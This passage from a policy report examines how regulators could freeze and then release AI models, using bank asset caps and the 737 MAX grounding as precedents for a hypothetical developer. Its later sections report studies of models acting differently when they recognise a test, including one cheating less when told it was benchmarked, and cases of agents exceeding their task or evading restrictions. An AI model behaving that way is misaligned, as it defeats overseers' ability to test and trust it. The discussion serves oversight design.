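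The rest of the order stayed in force for another nine months. The Federal Reserve ended it on March 5, 2026, once the bank had completed both outside reviews and shown that its new risk programme was effective.

### TD Bank

On October 10, 2024, the OCC imposed the same kind of cap on the two American banks owned by Canada's TD Bank Group, along with several restrictions that the Fed had not imposed on Wells Fargo. TD had pleaded guilty to charges over its failure to prevent money laundering, and US authorities imposed more than $3 billion in penalties. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), since at least 2020 TD had processed hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions with clear signs of highly suspicious activity.

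The cap is $434 billion, the banks' combined assets on September 30, 2024. The OCC applied it only to the companies where the failures occurred. It does not cover TD Securities or the group's businesses in Canada and elsewhere, as TD Bank Group (2024) told investors.

TD also needs the OCC's clearance for every new product or service until the OCC accepts its rewritten procedures for judging money-laundering risk. After that, TD needs clearance only for products with medium or high risk. It needs clearance for every new branch and market for as long as the order is in force.

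If TD misses the deadline in its approved plan, the OCC can make it cut its assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion if it is at the cap. The OCC can demand up to another 7% for each further year of noncompliance. These cuts address a weakness of a plain cap, which has little effect on a bank that had no plans to grow. A senior OCC official may temporarily suspend the cap in unusual circumstances. Before TD's American banks pay a dividend, their board must certify that they have put enough money and staff into the repairs.

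TD responded to the cap by shrinking its U.S. assets. American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap* says the bank disposed of some American loans to make room for credit cards, home-equity lending and loans to smaller companies. TD expected to lose about $1.5 billion on the restructuring, but it could then expand its core lending at its usual rate for several years without reaching the limit. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, the American business earned $595 million, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*, up from $35 million a year earlier, when restructuring costs offset most of the profit.

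TD spent $561 million on its U.S. remediation this year and expects to complete its own part of the work in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). It also plans to open 100 American branches by the end of 2028, if regulators allow it.

### Limits on products and customers in India and Germany

Regulators elsewhere have restricted the part of the business that was under strain. HDFC Bank, India's largest private bank, had two years of failures in its online services, including one in November 2020 that began with a power cut at its main data centre. Days later the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, told it to stop taking on new credit card customers and to halt all launches under its "Digital 2.0" programme and of other new software meant to bring in business. BloombergQuint's *RBI Bars HDFC Bank From Digital Launches,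 Sourcing New Credit Card Customers* reported that the RBI also told the board to work out who was responsible.

The RBI let HDFC issue cards again in August 2021, after an outside auditor examined the bank's systems (BQ Prime's *RBI Lifts All Restrictions Placed On HDFC Bank*), but kept the ban on digital launches for seven more months. During the card ban, HDFC lost almost 559,000 card customers while its competitors added 2.7 million accounts, according to S&P Global. An AI developer that could not take new customers would probably lose them to rivals too.

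The Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) 2024 order against Kotak Mahindra Bank is closer to what an AI regulator might need. The bank had to stop signing up customers online and issuing credit cards, but it kept serving existing customers. *Supervisory Action against Kotak Mahindra Bank Limited* (2024) explains that inspections found serious faults in the bank's computer systems two years running. The RBI found the bank's reports of its corrections "inadequate, incorrect or not sustained". The bank's digital business was also growing quickly, which put more load on the same systems. The RBI froze the two activities that added to the load and removed the restrictions after an external audit.

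In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin limited growth without stopping it. The online bank N26 had expanded faster than its controls, so from November 2021 BaFin let it take on no more than 50,000 new customers a month. BaFin also capped N26's mortgage-backed lending at €500 million and appointed a special commissioner to monitor the repairs to its controls. According to BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), the customer limit was meant to slow growth and so free staff and money for checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments. BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 in December 2023, according to Born2Invest, and removed it in June 2024. By then N26 had spent more than €100 million on compliance in two years (Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024)).

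BaFin's earlier measures against N26 were not enough. In December 2025 the regulator imposed new restrictions and a second monitor on the bank, after a 2024 audit helped reveal serious deficiencies, particularly in how the bank managed risk and complaints (Bloomberg Law's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025)).

| Bank | Limit | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
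| Wells Fargo | Total assets of $1.95 trillion | February 2, 2018 | June 3, 2025 | 7 years 4 months |
| TD Bank (US) | Total assets of $434 billion; clearance for new products and branches | October 10, 2024 | Still in force | More than 2 years |
| HDFC Bank | No new card customers | December 2, 2020 | August 2021 | 8 months |
| HDFC Bank | No digital launches | December 2, 2020 | March 11, 2022 | 15 months |
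| Kotak Mahindra Bank | No new online customers or credit cards | April 24, 2024 | February 12, 2025 | Almost 10 months |
| N26 | 50,000 new customers a month, later 60,000 | November 6, 2021 | June 1, 2024 | Almost 2 years 7 months |

The Indian bans were much shorter than the cap on Wells Fargo, probably because an auditor can check a bank's computer systems faster than it can check how a whole company is managed. When a fault is narrow, the regulator can impose a narrow freeze, which is easier to end.

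No regulator has yet banned a large technology company from releasing anything new. The FTC's untested 2023 proposal for Meta would have come closest, but it lacked the OCC's distinction between risky and harmless products. Software companies change their products almost every day. The proposal's wording covered modified products as well as new ones, so correcting a spelling mistake could have required the same approval as launching a new social network.

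### What a regulator could freeze at an AI developer

A bank already reports its total assets every quarter, and that single figure rises with almost everything the bank does. AI developers have no close equivalent, so a regulator would have to choose among several narrower targets.

| What the order freezes | Risk it stops | Risk it leaves | How to measure compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Further spread of a fault in that model | The same fault in the developer's other models | Digital fingerprint of the model file; records of who can use it |
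| All new releases | A new model reaching the public with an old fault | Misuse of models already on sale; internal use | List of every model that outsiders can reach |
| Capability expansions | An existing model becoming more dangerous | The danger it already poses | Tests before and after each change; list of its tools and permissions |
| New customers or computing use | More people gaining access, or existing users doing more | Attackers who already have accounts | New accounts; tokens produced; hours of chip time |
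| Internal deployment | Accidents and misuse inside the company | Misuse by customers | Staff accounts, activity logs and chip time |
| Training of the next model | A more capable model existing before the repair | Everything that existing models can do | Chip time and arithmetic operations used in training |

The June suspension of Fable 5 covered a single model, in its two versions. If several models share the faulty part, such as a badly trained classifier that Halden uses on both H-4 and H-5, an order should name that part and cover every model that depends on it.

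A ban on new customers is easy to check if each account belongs to one person, as at N26. It works less well when a developer sells to other companies, because one existing customer might build H-4 into an app with a million users. The regulator could instead cap the number of tokens H-4 produces, averaged over perhaps eight weeks so that one busy day wouldn't put Halden in breach. Chip time is a poorer measure, since a more efficient version of H-4 could serve twice as many people on the same chips.

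A cap on total use lets the company choose which customers to keep. TD used the limited room under its cap for the lending it most wanted to keep, and Halden would probably reserve H-4 for the customers who paid most. It might drop students and keep a large software company whose staff could do far more damage with a jailbreak. A cap therefore slows the spread of a fault but doesn't shift use toward safer customers. If the danger comes from one kind of work, such as help with power-grid software, the regulator should limit that work directly.

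The case for covering internal deployment depends on the fault. A jailbreak is dangerous mainly when outsiders use it, since Halden's engineers have little reason to attack a power grid. But if H-5 ignores instructions or finds ways around restrictions on its access, Halden's own offices could be one of the worst places to use it. There it might have access to the company's source code, its computers and the safeguards on its other models, and no customer would be present to notice a problem. Halden might also use H-5 to write code and training data for its successor, H-6, and so build the fault into the new model before anyone had repaired it.

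The main objection to an internal ban is that engineers can't repair a model they aren't allowed to run, so the order could let a named group of staff use H-5 for testing and repair, on computers cut off from the company's other systems, while barring its use for ordinary coding and research. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the activity logs with the chip time Halden had bought. This would be harder than checking a ban on releases, where a breach would be public. It would be harder still if Halden owned its data centres and had no supplier's bills to show. An internal ban therefore needs inspectors with access to the company's systems, and it makes most sense when the fault is in how the model behaves or when the developer has misled the regulator.

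Stopping the training of the next model goes further than any bank order described here. It would be justified if H-6 was likely to be dangerous merely by existing, for instance because thieves had already copied one of Halden's models and the company had not secured its computers. For most other faults, a stop is hard to justify. A training run takes months, so a pause of a few weeks may delay the next release without preventing any harm, and repairs often require training too. A milder order would let the run continue at its planned size but forbid a larger one, somewhat like the limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act draft.

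### Telling a new capability from maintenance

Developers change their models constantly, and most of the changes are harmless. An order that covers capability expansions has to distinguish a faster billing page from a tool that lets H-4 control a customer's computer. It can't rely on the developer's version numbers, because the developer can call a much stronger model a minor update.

Some changes should automatically count as expansions: releasing a model trained from scratch, giving an existing model a new tool or access to new systems, letting it work longer without human approval, and loosening a safeguard. For any other change, including further training, testers would compare the changed model's scores on dangerous tasks with those of the version on sale when the order began. The change would count as an expansion if the scores rose by more than chance could explain.

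Suppose H-4 completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and its score varies between 28% and 32% when testers repeat the test without changing anything. If Halden updates the model to improve its Spanish and it then scores 31%, the update is maintenance. If an update that improves its programming raises the score to 38%, Halden needs approval for that update, even if the company has never mentioned hacking to its customers.

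The comparison must always be with the version on sale when the freeze began. Otherwise Halden could make ten updates that each added one percentage point, none of them large enough to notice, and end up with a model that completed 40% of the tasks. The Fed avoided the same problem by measuring Wells Fargo against its end-2017 assets for as long as the cap lasted.

The OCC's order against TD suggests how to run such a test without overloading the regulator. At first, every change except a security fix would need clearance. During this period, Halden would write a procedure for sorting its changes, and the regulator would check it on real examples. Halden could then sort changes itself. It would release maintenance changes without waiting, file the test scores, and seek approval only for expansions. Independent testers would repeat a random sample of the tests, using tasks that Halden had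 not seen. If they found that Halden had misclassified an expansion, every change would need clearance again.

The test can't detect a dangerous ability that none of its tasks measure, so new tools and greater autonomy should count regardless of the scores. It also misses changes in price and speed. If Halden cut H-4's price by 90%, the model's score would stay the same, but an attacker could afford ten times as many attempts. A cap on total use would limit that effect.

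### Why security fixes need an exemption

The RBI restricted Kotak partly because the bank handled software patches poorly. A freeze that made the bank wait for permission to install patches would have made that problem worse. The same is true of an AI developer. While Halden waited for clearance to block a jailbreak, anyone who knew the technique could keep using it.

Halden should be free to release a security fix at once, as long as it tells the regulator within a day or so and runs the capability tests afterwards. The fix must not include new features. If the fix expands what H-4 can do, the regulator could order Halden to replace the fix.

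Retraining can make that a difficult choice. Suppose Halden retrains H-4 to resist the jailbreak, and the new version also scores 36% on the hacking tasks. Returning to the old version would bring back the jailbreak, but keeping the new one would leave a more capable model on sale during a freeze. Halden could avoid this problem by keeping the old model unchanged and adding a separate filter, which would block the dangerous requests without making the model more capable.

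### Halden under a narrow and a broad order

Suppose testers have confirmed the jailbreak in H-4 and found that it also works on H-5, which is finished but not yet on sale. The regulator is considering two orders, each lasting 13 weeks. The narrow one covers only H-4 and forbids Halden from adding customers or expanding the model's capabilities. The broad one applies to the whole company. It forbids all new releases and expansions, caps H-4's output at its recent average, and limits internal use of H-5 to testing and repair. Neither order stops Halden from training H-6.

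| What Halden wants to do | Narrow order | Broad order |
|---|---|---|
| Block the jailbreak in H-4 | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
| Let H-4 run programs on customers' computers | No | No |
| Sell H-5 | Yes | No |
| Launch a small model that only transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Let a hospital that already uses H-4 double its use | Yes | Only if other customers use less |
| Have H-5 write software for training H-6 | Yes | No |
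| Have H-5 help engineers test its own safeguards | Yes | Yes |

Under the narrow order, people who can't sign up for H-4 can buy H-5, which has the same weakness, and Halden might lose little money. The broad order prevents this, but it also restricts a speech model that could not help anyone attack a power grid, and it makes the hospital wait for other customers to cut back.

An order between the narrow and broad ones would do better. With the invented figures used earlier, stopping H-5 and new customers for H-4 averts $80 million of expected harm and costs $50 million. Suppose the narrow order averts only $10 million and costs $10 million, for no net benefit, while the broad order averts $90 million and costs $120 million. The broad order would then cost $70 million more than the middle order to avert another $10 million of harm.

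A different failure would change what the freeze should cover. If Halden had falsified its test results, the regulator would have good reason to hold back every release, even the speech model, until outsiders had checked the data. If H-5 had escaped from a test environment, the ban on using it for ordinary work inside the company might prevent more harm than the ban on selling it.

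## How a freeze ends, and how aviation regulators return aircraft to service

Whichever order Halden received, it would need to know what conditions it had to meet to get its products back. Aviation has the fullest public record of a regulator setting such conditions. Since 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has restricted Boeing's 737 MAX twice, first by grounding it and later by limiting how many Boeing could build.

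### The grounding of the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. The FAA (2020) found that in both cases bad data from a single sensor had activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

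Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger than those on the previous 737 and sat higher and farther forward. In rare situations, such as close to a stall, this made the pilot's control column feel lighter than FAA rules allow. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) got too high.

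A faulty sensor could falsely indicate a high angle. The pilots could counter MCAS with a switch, but five seconds after they released it, the software pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so after several in a row the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to fix the software. The MAX kept flying, and its safety depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting in time. The second crash came four months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after satellite tracking data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes had a common cause.

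The agency ended up with a list of seven faults, each with its own repair.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | MCAS compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS pushed the nose down again after each correction | It can push only once each time the angle gets too high |
| Repeated pushes could overpower the pilots | A limit leaves pilots enough control to raise the nose |
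| Crews could not manage the moving stabilizer and many alerts at once | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A very rare flight-computer fault required pilots to react quickly | The flight computers check each other and shut down false commands |
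| A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and nobody noticed | An independent check after each repair, and a sensor test on every aircraft before it flew again |

Some of the repairs went beyond what had caused the crashes. Boeing began by changing when MCAS switches on and resets, but during testing the FAA looked more broadly at the system that adjusts the stabilizer, which turned up the rare computer fault. Boeing also concluded that some of the system's wires ran closer together than FAA rules allow, and had to separate or reroute them. A plan written in the week of the grounding would probably not have covered either problem.

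More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff spent over 60,000 hours working full-time on the 737 MAX review. Only about 50 of those hours were the agency's own flight or simulator tests. The FAA also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests, so most of the test evidence came from the company that wanted the grounding lifted. To make up for that, the FAA kept for itself every decision about whether a change met the rules, and it appointed a board of experts who had played no part in the original certification. Airline crews from several countries tried the new procedures and training, because a Boeing test pilot might cope with a failure that an ordinary crew could not handle. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, flew a MAX himself in September 2020, according to FlightGlobal.

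Dickson lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. Before an aircraft could return to service, its owner had to make the required changes and pilots had to complete the new training. The FAA would also inspect every newly built MAX in person and review each US airline's training programme, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

Other countries made their own decisions about aircraft on their registers, but all the regulators reviewed the same data from Boeing. Nine foreign authorities had also joined an American-led review of how the FAA originally certified the flight controls.

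The exit test covered the aircraft's design and the pilot training needed to fly it. The FAA left airline maintenance practices to others, although it accepted that they might have contributed to the crashes. A review of flight-control software also could not establish how carefully Boeing's factories assembled each aircraft, and the next failure originated in those factories.

### The cap on production

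In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. The plug was missing four key bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). Inspecting finished aircraft is a poor way to catch this kind of fault, because the cabin wall hides the bolts.

The FAA let Boeing keep building the MAX but capped production at 38 a month, something it had never done before. It gave the company 90 days to write a plan for improving quality, then tracked a set of production indicators. The cap was more like a growth limit on a bank than a grounding, because it stopped Boeing from increasing the output of a process that was already producing faults.

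For much of 2024, the cap made little difference to output. Investigations and a machinists' strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks kept production well below 38 planes a month, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Because production was slow, inspectors also had less evidence of how the factories would perform at full speed.

The FAA has eased its restrictions on Boeing in stages. Starting September 29, 2025, it let the company issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an aircraft is safe to operate, for some MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said the change would let inspectors spend more time watching production. In October, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the agency raised the cap on MAX production to 42 aircraft a month (Yamat and Funk, 2025).

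In May 2026 the FAA approved production of 47 Boeing 737 MAXs a month. Boeing plans to go to 52 next, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026), and CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* puts that increase in 2027. Each step raises the rate by about 11%, so a new problem that went unnoticed at first would affect only a few more aircraft a month than at the previous rate.

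Boeing uses its own safety risk assessment to decide when it is ready for the next step, which is sensible as long as the FAA checks the answer. The agency has kept inspectors on site at Boeing's plants, where they also assess the company's safety culture, according to Xinhua's *U.S. aviation authority certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7 after nearly decade-long review* (2026). But a factory may not be able to sustain the production rate it is allowed. Four months after the FAA approved 47 aircraft a month, output had still not stabilized at that rate because wing production lagged, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

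The process is still going on. In late November, Boeing got its new assembly line in Everett, Washington, added to its production certificate, but the FAA still had to finish an audit before Boeing could deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

### A remediation plan for an AI model

At least one pause in AI work has had written conditions for ending it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of test design. By October 1 it had made the changes and could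 resume most of its testing, though more security work remained, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The conditions were specific, and the institute published them before it started work, which the Commerce Department did not do for Fable 5. But the institute also wrote the conditions itself and decided when it had met them. Halden could not do the same after a failed safety test, so its plan would need to give outsiders more to check.

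| Item | What Halden might write | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | The filter judges each message alone, so it misses a dangerous request spread over a long conversation. Halden's testers had tried only single messages. | "A user found an unusual prompt" |
| Fix | A new filter on H-4 and H-5 that reads the whole conversation | Staff will watch for suspicious accounts |
| Test | 3,000 new attempts by skilled testers, with the pass mark set in advance | Halden repeats the original prompt and the model refuses |
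| Independent check | Government testers use methods that Halden has not seen | A consultant reads Halden's test report |
| Deadline | Filter running in three weeks; test results in six | "As soon as practicable" |
| Monitoring after release | Weekly figures on failed and successful attacks for six months; notice of any serious bypass within a day | A count of blocked requests |

In its account of the root cause, Halden has to explain both how the jailbreak worked and why its own testers missed it. If Halden fixed only the filter, the same testers would miss the next weakness. The company should also look for related faults, as the FAA did with the flight computers. An attacker who can spread a request about power grids over a long conversation may be able to do the same with one about water plants.

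Finding the cause will sometimes be harder for an AI developer than it was for Boeing. Engineers could trace a false signal from the sensor to the stabilizer, but AI developers often can't trace a model's behavior to a particular part of the model. If H-5 had failed to follow its instructions and Halden did not know why, Halden should say so in its plan and put the protection outside the model, for instance by blocking the model's access to the systems it had misused.

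The FAA's rule about pilots is a good model for the fix. Under that rule, safety after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how fast the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Having Halden's staff read alerts and close suspicious accounts would be a reasonable stopgap for the first few days. As a permanent repair, it would repeat the mistake of November 2018, because an attacker might get what he needs before anyone reads the alert.

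A repair can also cause new problems. The FAA made Boeing check that the new MCAS had not worsened the aircraft's handling near a stall. Halden could pass any jailbreak test by blocking every question about electricity, but that would make H-4 useless to grid engineers. Its plan should therefore limit the number of legitimate questions blocked as well as the number of successful attacks.

### How much risk can remain

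A freeze would never end if the regulator waited for a model with no jailbreaks. The FAA required Boeing to build an aircraft that can keep flying safely when a sensor fails, rather than a sensor that never fails. The equivalent requirement for Halden is to meet a stated level of risk, with other defences in place for the attacks that get through.

Tests can put a ceiling on the success rate of an attack. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves

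(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts the true rate could still be 1%. After 3,000 it is probably no higher than 0.1%. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how often people try. If attackers made 10,000 attempts a month, up to ten might get through.

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent and that testers attack the model as criminals would. But real attackers learn from their failures and can copy techniques that worked for others. A pass mark should therefore include a second requirement, based on how much effort a successful attack takes. For example, passing might require that five specialists with full knowledge of the filter work for two weeks without finding a reliable way past it.

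How strict the standard for ending a freeze should be also depends on what the developer would do once the freeze ends. With the invented figures used earlier, a 13-week freeze was worth its $50 million cost when the chance of a $10 billion attack was 2%. The freeze is no longer worth that cost once a repair brings the chance below 1.25%.

Suppose Halden's new filter brings the chance down to 1%, and three more weeks of work would bring it down to 0.2%. If Halden would finish the work anyway, the regulator should lift the freeze now, because another three weeks would cost about $11.5 million and avert only about $9 million in harm. But if Halden would stop work as soon as H-5 went on sale, keeping the freeze would get the repair finished, which would remove $80 million of expected harm in the next 13 weeks alone. The regulator could therefore reasonably lift a freeze earlier for a developer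 with a record of finishing its repairs than for one without.

### Who checks the repair, and how long it takes

Government testers are the obvious choice to check the fix for a dangerous jailbreak, since they can use classified information about real attackers. They can also work quickly. During the 18 days of the June controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier and CAISI tested it. That repair was narrow and had the whole government's attention, so a month might be a fairer estimate for an ordinary case.

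The main limit is staff. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks computing power would be less of a constraint than the cost of experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Many would have to come from those companies, so CAISI would need rules to keep staff from reviewing their former employers. Because people are not the best judges of their own mistakes, CAISI should also follow the FAA's example and have people who did not approve the original model review the repair.

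Licensed private auditors could add capacity, but Khan points out that hardly anyone is qualified to audit a frontier developer today. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditors itself and rotating them. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing may be faster to set up than a new private auditing industry. Private auditors would make more sense as the number of model versions and internal deployments grows.

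Outside audits would probably also be slower, at least at first. HDFC and Kotak waited eight months or more before outside audits helped get their restrictions lifted. If an audit of H-5 took that long, Halden might replace the model before the auditor finished, and the regulator would receive a report on a model no longer in use.

An embedded monitor, an inspector who works inside the company, avoids much of this delay. The monitor already has access to the logs and knows the engineers, so checking that a filter is running might take a day or two. The FAA's inspectors at Boeing's plants do similar work. But a monitor who spends years with one company may come to share its views, and one person is unlikely to have the skills to try every kind of attack on a model. For Halden, the best arrangement would be to use government testers for the decision to lift the freeze and a monitor for the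 months afterward.

A law also has to cover late evaluations. OpenAI's proposal would have let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, which would have weakened the check most when the agency was busy. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. That is the better rule for a developer that has just failed a safety test, though the regulator should have to explain the delay, and no extension should be open-ended.

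Halden might need approval in several jurisdictions. The European Commission could restrict H-4 under its own powers and keep that restriction after the United States had lifted its own. Regulators could still save months by working from the same test results, as they did with the MAX, while each made its own decision.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft, which flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, a frontier model may behave differently when it appears to be under test. This weakens test results as a basis for ending a freeze.

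UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected. Models increasingly consider whether they are in a test, and they sometimes act differently when they believe someone is watching.

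The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests gave the models long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use.

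The researchers then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its score, and a correct description moved the score in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A model may therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood what the testers want, and a regulator could keep H-5 off the market for a fault that its customers would rarely see.

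A smaller experiment found an effect that would worry a regulator more, because the model behaved better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the researcher added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to trust a good score from a test that looks like a test.

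How much this matters for an exit depends on the fault. Halden's new filter is a separate system that looks for dangerous requests, so testers can measure how well it works even if H-4 suspects it is being tested. They would have more trouble if Halden had instead trained H-4 to refuse such requests, and much more if the fault was that H-5 evaded restrictions when it worked alone. In that last case, a model that had learned to tell when it was being observed would also behave well in tests, so good behavior would not by itself show that the fault was fixed.

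Halden could run each test twice, with and without signs that it is a test, and report the difference. Suppose H-5 breaks a restriction on 1% of tasks labeled as tests and on 6% of the same tasks without the label. The regulator should work from the 6%, though H-5 may still have guessed that it was being tested. Developers don't yet report this difference consistently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for publishing how often awareness of a test shaped its latest model's choices but giving almost no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed as a result.

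Testers can also build tasks from records of real work, with personal details removed, so that the tasks contain fewer clues that they are tests. These methods cannot fully replace evidence from real use, and a completely frozen model produces very little such evidence.

### Plan approval, completed repair, or release in stages

The invented figures support the earlier argument for making Halden finish its repair before selling H-5. Each week of the freeze averts about $6.2 million in expected harm and costs about $3.8 million. Suppose the regulator approves Halden's repair plan in week 3 and testers confirm the repair in week 8. Allowing sales from week 3 would save about $19 million but lead to about $31 million in expected harm. Ending a freeze at plan approval would be better only if the remaining danger were much smaller or the wait much more expensive. That could be the case for a developer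 that only had to improve its record-keeping.

Ending a freeze as soon as the required work is complete works well when a test can show whether the fix works, as with the filter. It works less well when the fault lies in a model's behavior, because the model would reach millions of users in one day, before the regulator had any real-world evidence of how it behaves. Releasing the model in stages helps, and the FAA's step-by-step increases in Boeing's production limit are a useful example to follow.

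| Stage | Who may use H-5 | What Halden needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named staff and government testers | Independent testers confirm the repair |
| 2 | 20 vetted companies | Four weeks without a serious failure, with logs open to the monitor |
| 3 | Existing H-4 customers, with a cap on total use | Eight weeks in which failures are no more common than the tests predicted |
| 4 | Everyone | Nothing; reporting continues for six months |

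The stages must begin only after the known fault is repaired. If Halden could reach stage 2 with the jailbreak still working, the stages would amount to plan approval.

The early stages include few customers, so a lack of incidents can easily give false comfort. If one customer in 10,000 tries to attack a power grid, 20 vetted companies will almost certainly include none, and four weeks without an attack won't show whether the filter works. Stage 2 can show how H-5 behaves over long tasks in real offices, but the company can't gather evidence about rare attackers until stage 3. The FAA had a similar problem when Boeing's machinists were on strike, because it could learn little about how the factory would run when busy.

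Someone also has to watch for the evidence. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide the oversight of AI into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. The institute's December findings concern monitoring specifically, so a regulator can't assume that a model is behaving well because its logs show no problems. Monitoring is still useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported from the institute's findings in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Halden should therefore start H-5 on work whose results people can check, and only later give it jobs where it could do damage that nobody would see.

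The order should also allow a return to an earlier stage without a new case. If a serious bypass appeared in stage 3, H-5 would again be limited to the 20 companies until Halden had fixed the bypass. Halden could not take back downloaded copies, so it would have to meet the standard for stage 4 before publishing H-5 as a file.

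## Whether the threat of a freeze deters safety failures

Releasing H-5 in stages protects the public from a developer whose fault regulators have already found. Supporters of freezes think the threat of one will also make developers careful before anything goes wrong, including developers that no regulator has ever stopped.

A freeze could reduce harm in three ways. While it lasts, no customer can misuse H-5 because Halden isn't selling it, which criminologists call incapacitation. Halden may also behave better afterwards because it has learned the consequences of a failure (specific deterrence), and its competitors may take more care to avoid the same treatment (general deterrence).

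A freeze can incapacitate a model, or take it out of use, even if the threat of one doesn't deter managers. While Fable 5 was offline in June, no customer could use it in an attack. The main limit of incapacitation is that attackers can turn to other models. Deterrence is harder to establish because it depends on how managers weigh a likely gain against an uncertain loss.

### When a shortcut pays

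The standard model of that choice comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else. If the offence brings a gain *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p* and the penalty is worth *f* in money, the offender can expect

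*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* measures how much the offender values each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average result, the shortcut pays when *Y* is greater than *p* × *f*. With a fine, *f* is the amount of the fine. With a freeze, it is the profit lost per day times the number of days.

Suppose Halden could skip 30 days of safeguard tests and start selling H-5 that much sooner. In this invented example H-5 earns $400,000 in profit a day, so the shortcut is worth $12 million. There is a 40% chance that government testers will find the weakness that Halden's own tests would have caught. A 13-week freeze would cost Halden $36.4 million in lost profit. (The $50 million used earlier also included losses to users.)

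| Penalty | Cost to Halden if imposed | Expected cost | Average result of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine capped at $1 million | $1 million | $0.4 million | Gain of $11.6 million |
| 13-week freeze | $36.4 million | $14.6 million | Loss of $2.6 million |
| 13-week freeze that the regulator imposes only half the time | $36.4 million | $7.3 million | Gain of $4.7 million |
| Fine of $40 million | $40 million | $16 million | Loss of $4 million |

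Whether the freeze deters Halden doesn't depend on its daily profit. The shortcut gains 30 days of sales but carries a 40% chance of losing 91 days, an average loss of about 36 days. The freeze would deter a developer ten times as profitable just as much, while a $1 million fine would deter it even less. A freeze deters a shortcut like this when its length, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the time saved. If the chance were only 20%, the freeze would have to last more than 150 days.

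The last row of the table shows that a large enough fine deters Halden just as well, which weakens the case for freezes. Becker's reasoning favours the fine because it moves money from the offender to the public with little net loss to society, whereas most other punishments also hurt people who did nothing wrong. When a regulator freezes H-5, Halden loses profit that the public doesn't receive, and customers have to do without the model.

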